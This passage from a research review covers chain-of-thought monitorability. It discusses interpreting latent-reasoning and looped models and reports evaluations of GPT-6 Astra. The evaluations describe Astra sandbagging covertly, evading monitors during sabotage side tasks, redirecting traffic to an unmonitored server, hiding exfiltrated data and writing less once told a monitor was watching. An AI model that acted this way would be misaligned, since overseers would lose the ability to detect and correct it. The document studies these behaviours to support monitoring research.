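The probe beat both monitors on every test set, before and after training. It had the advantage of labelled examples, and a more capable monitor might have matched it. For a known danger with plenty of examples, a probe may therefore be more accurate and use much less compute. Text monitors remain more useful for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

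A better monitor or prompt can't reveal knowledge that a model doesn't write down. When Llama 3.2 3B got one of the arithmetic problems wrong, Kudo and colleagues' probes often found the correct value in its activations at an earlier step, even though the text contained only the wrong one. Similarly, in the hiring experiment described earlier, the names on the CVs influenced decisions, but the reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity.

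The text also can't explain how the model computes a single step, because the model writes nothing during a forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working gave 0.8 as the cosine, and only the attribution graph connected that number to the user's suggestion. For the same reason, a monitor can't establish from the text alone that the account is true. It can detect contradictions and missing steps, but it would miss a consistent fabrication. Testing for fabrication requires resampling, changes to the prompt or access to activations.

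Such checks can be limited to a sample of what a model writes. In the earlier comparison, running dictionaries on all 80 layers for 1% of chains would take as much computation as having the small monitor read every chain.

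## 2025 and 2026: interpreting models that reason in vectors

A model can run extra forward passes, or repeat some of its layers, without writing anything for a text monitor to check. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It is still inference scaling, but its intermediate results are activation vectors, which people can't read directly.

### Feeding vectors back into the model

An ordinary forward pass ends with the choice of a token, which starts the next pass. In continuous chain of thought, the model skips this choice and uses its last activation vector as the next input:

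zₖ₊₁ = g(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the final-layer vector from one reasoning step, zₖ₊₁ is the input to the next, and g either leaves the vector unchanged or passes it through a small network. One marker starts the latent reasoning, and another ends it after a fixed number of vectors, often six. The model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes two widely studied designs. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, until no written steps remain. CODI trains a single model both to write out its steps and to reason in vectors. When the model reasons in vectors, training pulls its activations just before the answer towards the ones it has when it writes out the steps.

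A model doesn't sample tokens during latent reasoning, so the same question always produces the same vectors. Researchers therefore can't resample a step to see what else the model might have done. But gradients can pass from the answer back to the first vector, which they can't do through a sampled token.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, does its extra computation before choosing each token, by sending the activations through the same block of layers repeatedly. If F layers run once and a block of B layers runs T times, the activations go through F + B × T layers. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, has a repeating block of four layers between two pairs of layers that run once, so the total is 68 when the block runs 16 times.

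Ouro receives the prompt once and carries it forward in its activations. Huginn starts its loop from random numbers and receives the prompt again at every repetition. Both models can still write a chain of thought, whereas Coconut and CODI replace it with vectors.

Both approaches increase opaque serial depth, because the model performs more consecutive steps between readable tokens. If vectors replaced a whole chain of thought, researchers would have no text to read before the answer.

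### What a vector can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17 bits. Each of Ouro's vectors has 2,048 entries of 16 bits, or 32,768 bits in total, about 1,900 times as many. Six such vectors can hold more bits than 10,000 tokens. This is only an upper bound, because the next pass has to be able to use the information, and tiny differences between vectors may not affect what that pass computes.

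A vector could also, in principle, represent several partial solutions at once, whereas drawing a token discards the alternatives. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite theoretical work suggesting that representing several at once should help with problems such as finding a path through a graph.

A major attraction of latent reasoning for developers is that it takes less computation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that written chains can reach tens of thousands of tokens, while latent methods typically use about ten vectors. Experiments have shown smaller savings. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of the model Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics. The CODI version scored 56.0% with an average of 13 tokens and vectors, and the version that wrote its steps as short equations scored 59.4% with 30 tokens. Coconut scored 35.7%, not far above the 30.1% of a version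 that answered immediately.

The appeal of looped models is that they add computation without adding weights to store. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) predicts that developers will explicitly optimise future models for latent computation.

### One arithmetic problem in detail

In December 2025, researchers advised by Neel Nanda and others from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a short study of a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem from the study, a team of 3 people recruits 5 more, and then every member recruits another 2. Someone writing out the solution would calculate 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The model instead went through six rounds of latent reasoning and wrote only the answer.

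The researchers decoded its vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an activation vector and lists the most probable tokens. The third vector decoded to "8" with high probability, and the fifth to "16". Most other tokens had very low probabilities and made little sense. The vectors did not contain 24, because the written training solutions left out the final step.

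Being able to read 16 in a vector doesn't prove that the model uses that value, so the researchers replaced vectors and checked how the answers changed. They used 1,000 problems, made by filling 20 templates with different numbers. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems with the same intermediate value didn't change accuracy, but using averages from problems with different values reduced accuracy noticeably. Random replacements for the vectors after the fifth did no harm, so those vectors seemed to be unnecessary.

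A more specific test replaced only the fifth vector, which should change the answer in a predictable way. For example, replacing the vector for 16 with the vector for 20 should make the model answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than with a random vector, though still not very often. The prompt still pointed to the original answer, which the model could partly work out without its vectors.

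To remove this other route, the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the prompt, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% in normal runs. Vectors from different problems with the same two intermediate values worked just as well, so the vectors' effect came mainly from those values.

This account of one calculation is convincing, but the calculation was only part of what the model did. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% when it reasoned in vectors and 42.1% when it wrote out its steps. The vectors therefore made a difference on a small share of the problems.

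### How often decoding works

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions in the vectors of Coconut and CODI versions of both Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They decoded each vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers in a known correct solution, in a workable order. When the models had answered correctly, the search found a solution 65% to 93% of the time. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it did not match just any solution.

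However, it could take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their vectors held results but not the numbers used to compute them. The reasoning may still be complete, since a model can retrieve the question's numbers through attention.

Because a monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the reasoning without it. They took the most likely whole number in each vector, listed the sums and products that could have produced it, and tested each candidate by changing a number in the question. If a vector holds 30 because the model multiplied 10 minutes by 3 puzzles, changing the 3 to 4 should change the 30 to 40.

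For the Coconut version of GPT-2, this produced a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The success rate was up to 49 percentage points lower for the Coconut version of Llama. It was also much lower for wrong answers, by up to 62 points for GPT-2. A failed reconstruction can therefore warn an overseer that an answer may be wrong, but the method is least informative about wrong answers, which are the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

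### Do the models need their vectors?

On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their tokens. The latent models apparently scored well on these puzzles because of what they learned in training rather than computation at inference time.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to decoding. As a control, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 Small on Coconut's schedule but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of vectors, so no step's output became the next step's input. Earlier researchers had seen the probability of the correct path rise from one Coconut vector to the next on logic puzzles, and had concluded that the model was searching. The control showed the same pattern.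 On arithmetic, the control's decoded tokens matched known intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors, or the fixed tokens in the control, and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Logic puzzles, before → after removal | Arithmetic, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered training schedule | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
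| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Coconut and CODI clearly depended on their vectors for arithmetic, which agrees with the replacement tests in the worked example. But one version of Coconut did better without its vectors, even though researchers could decode intermediate results from them too.

The largest models in this group of studies have 3 to 8 billion parameters. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied Coconut and CODI to two Llama models and Qwen3-8B. They trained a linear map from the vectors to the activations of a model writing the same steps, and the map brought the vectors much closer to those activations. The vectors gave the right top token 38% of the time when decoded directly. Chang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions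 of reasoning steps.

Their causal tests are less supportive. Removing every vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Swapping in the vectors from another problem changed 2.5%, while swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits that pushed an early vector towards a chosen answer changed up to 24% of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the model, but not that they normally carry its reasoning. Similar edits improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points across four benchmarks.

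The models were also weak for their size. With CODI, Qwen3-8B scored 62.1% on school mathematics. The older Qwen-2.5-7B scored far higher in Kurtulush's tests by writing out its steps.

### Longer calculations

Most of these problems need only a few steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, varied the number of steps in a CODI model with three layers. The model received a list of numbers and had to update a running value with each one:

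sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping the remainder after dividing by 50. Starting from 7, the input 9 gives 64, which becomes 14, and the input 4 then gives 57, which becomes 7.

With two updates, Liang and Pan could use the logit lens to read the intermediate value in all six vectors. They then gave the model a wrong early input and restored individual activations from a correct run. Restoring the first vector recovered the right answer about 80% of the time, but restoring one of the later vectors did not recover it, even though the value was readable there too. The model fetched the last input directly from the question just before answering.

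With three updates, both intermediate values appeared. With four to 31 updates, only the last one or two did, and giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't reliably make it represent more. The model could still do fairly well because many updates destroy information. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (mod 50), so after that step it doesn't matter which one came before. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values like this, so the answer usually depends mostly on the last few inputs.

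When Liang and Pan used a prime modulus such as 41 instead of 50, no multiplier mapped different values to the same result, so every input affected the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, and on long problems they found no intermediate values with the logit lens. They saw the same contrast in a second task built from arbitrary functions, so the result isn't limited to modular arithmetic.

Small transformers learned to solve a series of shuffles by writing down each arrangement, and this task also preserves all its information. Problems that preserve all their information are the ones that most need long serial computation, and the vectors neither worked well nor stayed readable on them.

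### Reading looped models

An early attempt to read a looped model found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and required an immediate answer. Huginn solved only 19% of them. For 67 of the problems it solved, the researchers tracked how highly the lens ranked the intermediate and final results at each repetition. If the model worked step by step, the intermediate result should have risen first, but both rose quickly together, with the final result ahead.

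The results depended heavily on the choice of lens. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while decoding the same activations through Huginn's last two layers returned digits. Repeating the block more times barely improved the model's performance. On school mathematics, it scored no more than 5% without written steps, even with 256 repetitions, but at least 25% with written steps.

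Wang and Reid (2026) had more success in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Their lens estimates how a small change in one layer's activations affects a chosen later layer, averages this over 1,000 texts, and uses the result to translate the activations before decoding them. They asked Ouro-2.6B about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the middle layers decoded to words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy", which is not in the prompt, appeared in the second loop and stayed. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared at the end of the second loop, but the answer didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

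The lens could also help explain an error. On a similar question about the currency before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira, but Huginn answered the euro. Italy was almost absent from Huginn's decoded activations.

Interventions confirmed that such content affects the output, but researchers had to adapt their methods to each model. Ouro rebuilds its intermediate concepts in every loop, so an edit lasted only if it covered all the remaining loops. Huginn recomputes its intermediate concepts from the prompt, which it receives again at each repetition. When Wang and Reid swapped that prompt for one that differed by one word, the output changed to match the new prompt in all 30 tests, even when they made the swap after 12 of the 16 repetitions.

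A standard lens aimed at Ouro's final output decoded only punctuation in the first three loops. Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop and found content that the standard lens had missed.

Repetition also reduces some of this work. Lenses that Wang and Reid fitted separately at different points in Huginn's loop were almost identical, so one repetition's lens can be used for the others. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found a likely reason. In three of the four looped models they studied, each layer's activations settled into nearly the same values at every repetition, while in the fourth, Ouro, they kept drifting. If dictionaries transferred as well as these lenses, a model with a repeating block of four layers would need far fewer dictionaries than its total depth suggests.

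It is less clear how much reasoning happens in the loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examined eight models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. In six of them, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first repetition, and the models behaved almost the same on harder mathematics problems. However, many tokens in any answer are easy to predict, so the later repetitions could still matter for the few that determine whether the answer is right.

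Looping may also affect what a model writes. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, gave Ouro models questions with the correct answer supplied as a user's guess, and told them to hide its influence. On logic questions, the written reasoning of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 77.9% for monitorability with four loops and 41.8% with eight, although the model wrote about as much and solved nearly as many problems. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so eight is an unusual setting. A different looped model was no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

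### Are these models good stand-ins for later ones?

The more hopeful reading of this research is that white-box methods could replace much of the lost text. Simple decoding recovers intermediate results, and replacing vectors can confirm that the model uses them. Early signs suggest that these methods could work for safety too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment on a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, where probes on the model's vectors detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned. It also cites a method that trains a decoder alongside the model so that each vector has to correspond to a written step.

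Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Liang and Pan have direct evidence for this. When they removed both the training objective that taught CODI to write its steps and the one that matched its activations to the writing mode, the readable intermediate values disappeared. When they removed only the matching objective, the values remained. The readable structure therefore depended on training with text, though without that training the model may have either stopped calculating step by step or continued in a form that the lens couldn't read.

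The paper that presents the worked example gives a similar warning about its own result, because more capable latent reasoning models, trained on broader tasks, could be substantially harder to interpret. A model that learned to use vectors purely through reinforcement learning, with no written solutions to imitate, might develop representations unlike words, and the logit lens would be a poor tool for interpreting them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise the same concern about models that learn latent reasoning during pre-training.

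Huginn and Ouro, the looped models, are better evidence on this point because they learned to use their loops during pre-training, and Wang and Reid could still decode unspoken concepts in both. But training also pushed their looped activations towards a form that decodes into words, because the output layer read them after every loop in Ouro and after varying numbers of loops in Huginn. The open looped models available for comparison are also tiny by commercial standards, with at most a few billion parameters, though some commentators have speculated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is looped.

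The evidence therefore supports the hopeful reading well for short calculations in small models that learned from written steps, but much more weakly elsewhere. A more informative experiment would train two versions of the same model to reason in vectors, one with written examples and one without, on tasks where removing the vectors clearly lowers accuracy. Researchers could then compare how much they can decode from each version.

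## Autumn 2026: frontier models write down less of their reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Unlike Coconut and CODI, Astra still writes a chain of thought in words. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes. Anthropic reported a related change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

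### What monitors could learn from Astra's text

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors. One gets only the chain of thought, another gets only actions and outputs, and the third, the full-context monitor, gets everything. The first group of tests gave Astra no reason to hide anything. Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done.

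The tests come mainly from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, and are of three kinds. In intervention tests, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must predict something that can be checked independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

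The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing, and random guessing with even odds scores 0.25.

For both models, monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer. At most lengths, Astra scored lower than Sol, both when the monitor saw only the reasoning and when it saw everything. The gap in the reasoning-only scores narrowed as the chains got longer. OpenAI attributes most of that gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence and were more often empty or nearly empty than Sol's.

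When both models ran at medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol, and its reasoning was less monitorable in almost every test. Comparing chains of equal length therefore understates the drop in monitorability in ordinary use.

Longer reasoning didn't close the gap everywhere. When researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, as in the earlier hint experiments. In a set of impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

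Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but only part of that improvement is reassuring. In some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often. In another, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra was easier to catch because it usually put them in conspicuously encoded comments on a web page, whereas Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

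### Control over the written reasoning

OpenAI's tests from March 2026, described earlier, found that reasoning models could rarely follow instructions about their own chains of thought, such as writing only in lowercase. OpenAI repeated these tests on Astra using the question-answering tasks. Because longer chains are harder to control, it compared chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

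In one example, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether to obey the rule and then broke it. Sol switched mostly to symbols but also broke it. Astra wrote out the calculation in alternating letters. All three got the right answer. In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question of which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

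The second example reveals more about monitoring because the text about the sunlit desk contains nothing about how the model found the answer, while the calculation in alternating letters can still be read. Recalling a name probably doesn't require written steps, and control over the text is most useful to a model that can solve the problem without it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release and also found a large increase, with Astra following the constraints on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

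AISI also had trouble getting any reasoning text. OpenAI's interface for users provides summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside evaluator who depends on the summaries would have nothing to read wherever they are missing.

### Tests in which the model tried to hide

In its adversarial tests, OpenAI gave Astra a reason to avoid detection. In the sabotage test, the model worked on real programming tasks in a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems. It also had a secret side task, such as disabling monitoring or copying protected weights. OpenAI removed the secret instruction before showing the record to the monitors.

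Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors given only its reasoning, particularly when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage and reasoned little. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor given the full record. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, because Astra sometimes kept its actions below the highest alert level, which pages the security team. In one successful case, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored server while continuing genuine benchmark work, and described the change as a limited test.

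OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves when it merely knows about a monitor. It told Astra to attack a honeypot, a planted target. With no mention of monitoring, the reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message telling Astra that a monitor was reading only its reasoning. OpenAI did not ask Astra to hide, but Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest effort settings. A monitor with access to the actions still caught all of them.

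Seeing a model's actions helps much less with detecting sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. When OpenAI asked the models to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instruction also told them to evade detection, a monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

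The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions, even with the full record. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra could also make its cheating less visible in a monitorability test when asked to, which matters for monitoring research itself. A model that did this unprompted would make the monitors look worse than they are. It would be more dangerous for a model to appear monitorable in tests and be less monitorable elsewhere, but Astra couldn't raise its monitorability on request.

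OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while programming and hide the answers in its code. It chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but the full-context monitor always noticed. OpenAI therefore sees no evidence that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and expects evasion to be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning.

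That limit may be looser than the experiment suggests. Mathematics stands out in a programming session, and OpenAI had told the monitor to look for it. A model planning sabotage could write down which server stores the logs or when a backup runs, as an honest programmer would, and leave only the incriminating reasoning unwritten. Korbak and colleagues warned of this in 2025.

All of these adversarial results depend on instructions to misbehave. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions, which the company gives as its reason for releasing the model. The honeypot result is the main sign that Astra may evade monitoring without being told to, though OpenAI had to order the attack in that test too.

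### Half an hour of mathematics without writing

AISI's most striking result concerns no-CoT capability, or how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately. AISI expresses this as a time horizon at 50% reliability, which is the length of problem, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model solves half of the time. Researchers usually estimate a horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results, such as

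P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

On competition mathematics, AISI put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. If β were 1, Astra would solve about 76% of ten-minute problems without writing down any reasoning, and Sol about 26%. The percentages depend on β, but a more than eightfold increase in the horizon would mean that models now solve many problems in a single forward pass that they used to work through in the chain of thought.

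| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT horizon in mathematics (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about reasoning followed, 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions about reasoning followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Sandbagging caught from reasoning alone, when told to evade (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

AISI cautions that the horizon may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI also found in its own tests that, with reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including ones where it must answer immediately with a number and so has no room to reason in the answer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting to customers, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement.

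AISI had little time and could not complete tests of Astra as an agent. It concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

### Reports that Astra is a looped transformer

Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, processes the same text several times before choosing a token. According to the report, the technique improves answers but leaves less of the model's thinking visible.

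Many safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development so far for AI safety. Greenblatt recognised that the recurrence seemed limited, but worried more about what would happen if developers scaled it up until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, pointed out that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence greatly. The concern came partly from an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt and other outside investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to find out what happened.

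Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't want competitors to abandon readable reasoning in the mistaken belief that OpenAI had. Some critics then softened their view of Astra but remained worried about the direction.

A twofold increase in opaque serial depth is small. It lets a model do as many consecutive steps before each token as it previously could in two passes, so Astra would still have to write out intermediate steps for any calculation that needs a long sequence of them.

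But depth only limits how many steps a model can perform in a pass. Two models of the same depth can differ greatly in how well they use those steps, and so in how much they solve without writing down their reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, greater depth seems unlikely to explain the whole increase in Astra's horizon, although nobody has published how the horizon depends on depth.

OpenAI was also quite confident that architecture did not explain the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it had not placed significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, along with its no-CoT capability. The rise during reinforcement learning conflicts with OpenAI's March finding that additional training after pre-training reduced control, so the cause remained unclear.

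### OpenAI's study of the causes

In November, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. It uses no-CoT capability and control over the chain of thought as two proxies for monitorability.

Each proxy measures a different way for monitoring to fail. No-CoT capability is close to what Korbak and colleagues call necessity, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to reveal that reasoning. Control measures whether a model that does write out its reasoning can determine what the text looks like. OpenAI's published tests of Astra had measured no-CoT capability by switching reasoning off, and control by giving the model instructions about its reasoning.

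The study found that base models that predict text better (have lower perplexity) do more without a written chain of thought. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought.

OpenAI's September statement about Astra concerned control, so the architectural finding doesn't contradict it. But OpenAI had observed the two abilities rising together across several generations of models. If that pattern holds, an architecture that improves one might indirectly affect the other.

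The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the results from March. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics alone does not reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning, but training an agent to follow many detailed instructions might lead it to follow instructions about its chain of thought too, even if nobody grades the chain itself.

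Model-generated data could work similarly. Training examples written by an earlier model may follow explicit style rules far more often than ordinary web pages do. These explanations are guesses, and a developer would have to vary one part of the training at a time to test them.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It also warns that the two proxies are imperfect. Neither measures propensity, meaning whether a model will use these abilities to hide something. A model could score high on both and still write openly about everything it does, or score low on both and still leave out an influence it never needed to mention, as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did with hints in 2025.

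Skill at competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to how much of a sabotage plan a model can form without writing, and typing in lowercase is very different from deceiving a monitor. The direct tests on Astra partly fill this gap. Astra's reasoning was less informative even when nobody asked for concealment, and Astra also scored much higher on both proxies. Results from one model can't establish how closely the proxies track monitorability in general.

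### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a base model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

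Training a base model to lower its perplexity should also make it better at answering without writing out its reasoning. During ordinary pre-training, the model predicts each token in one forward pass and can't write notes first. If a document contains "37 × 48 = 1,776", the model can give 1,776 a high probability only if it has memorised the answer or calculates it within that pass. Documents often state conclusions without the working. As a model runs out of easy gains from grammar and common phrases, more of the remaining improvement probably has to come from predicting these conclusions.

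*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong analysis from 5 December, collects evidence for the link. It reports that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT time horizon, as defined in AISI's tests, of the finished model built from it. The analysis concludes that improving perplexity consistently increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and that architectural changes such as looping can increase it further.

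The correlation alone can't show that perplexity is the cause. Better base models also tend to be newer and larger, and developers usually improve the later stages of training at the same time. OpenAI's study is stronger evidence for a causal link because it examined pre-training as one of several possible influences, and the argument about one pass per token supplies a mechanism. Neither can reliably predict how much a given drop in perplexity will lengthen the next model's horizon.

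Comparisons between companies are especially difficult because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Two models that divide a document into different numbers of tokens can give it the same total probability and still have different perplexities. draganover asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexities and their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done. A series from a single laboratory, measured on the same text, would avoid much of this problem.

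### How the two kinds of scaling affect monitoring

Parameter scaling lowers perplexity. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that when training data isn't the bottleneck, the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters would therefore reduce the loss by about 16%. If the loss started at 2, perplexity would fall from 7.4 to 5.4. If lower perplexity means more unwritten reasoning, then making models bigger reduces what a monitor can learn from their text, even if nobody changes how they are trained to reason.

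In most of the evidence, longer written reasoning makes models easier to monitor. It gives the monitor more text and is harder for the model to control. In OpenAI's tests, it closed much of the gap between Astra and Sol.

Of the two models compared earlier, which use equal amounts of computation, the smaller one writes ten times as much text. It probably also needs more of that text, because it can do less in each pass. The smaller model is therefore the better choice for someone who relies on reading the reasoning, even though its longer chains make resampling and the use of dictionaries require more computation.

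Inference scaling offers this advantage only when the model writes out its reasoning. The extra computation in a looped transformer produces no text for a monitor to read. Developers also need reinforcement learning to make long reasoning productive, and OpenAI's study found that this training can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A model trained heavily for long reasoning could therefore write more and still be able to write less candidly.

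In practice, the best models combine all these changes. Astra came from better pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and it writes less than Sol at the same effort setting. Writing tokens takes time and money, so developers and customers have a reason to prefer a model that reaches the same answer with fewer. But when a reasoning step moves into the forward pass, researchers can no longer read it in the model's output.

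### The dispute over relying on the text

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking how its models generalise, but accepts that the company can rely on it less and less. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users in its first reasoning product, partly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it look good.

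The essay gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning untrained. Second, models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training has made models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

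Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. He suggests studying how different training objectives and forms of inference computation interact, and combining text monitors with monitors that read activations. Anwar and colleagues provide some support for this view, having shown experimentally that training can restore some lost monitorability. But the largest model in which they repaired shortened reasoning was gpt-oss-120b, and their method can't make a model need text for a problem that it can already solve in one pass. Pachocki also argues that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

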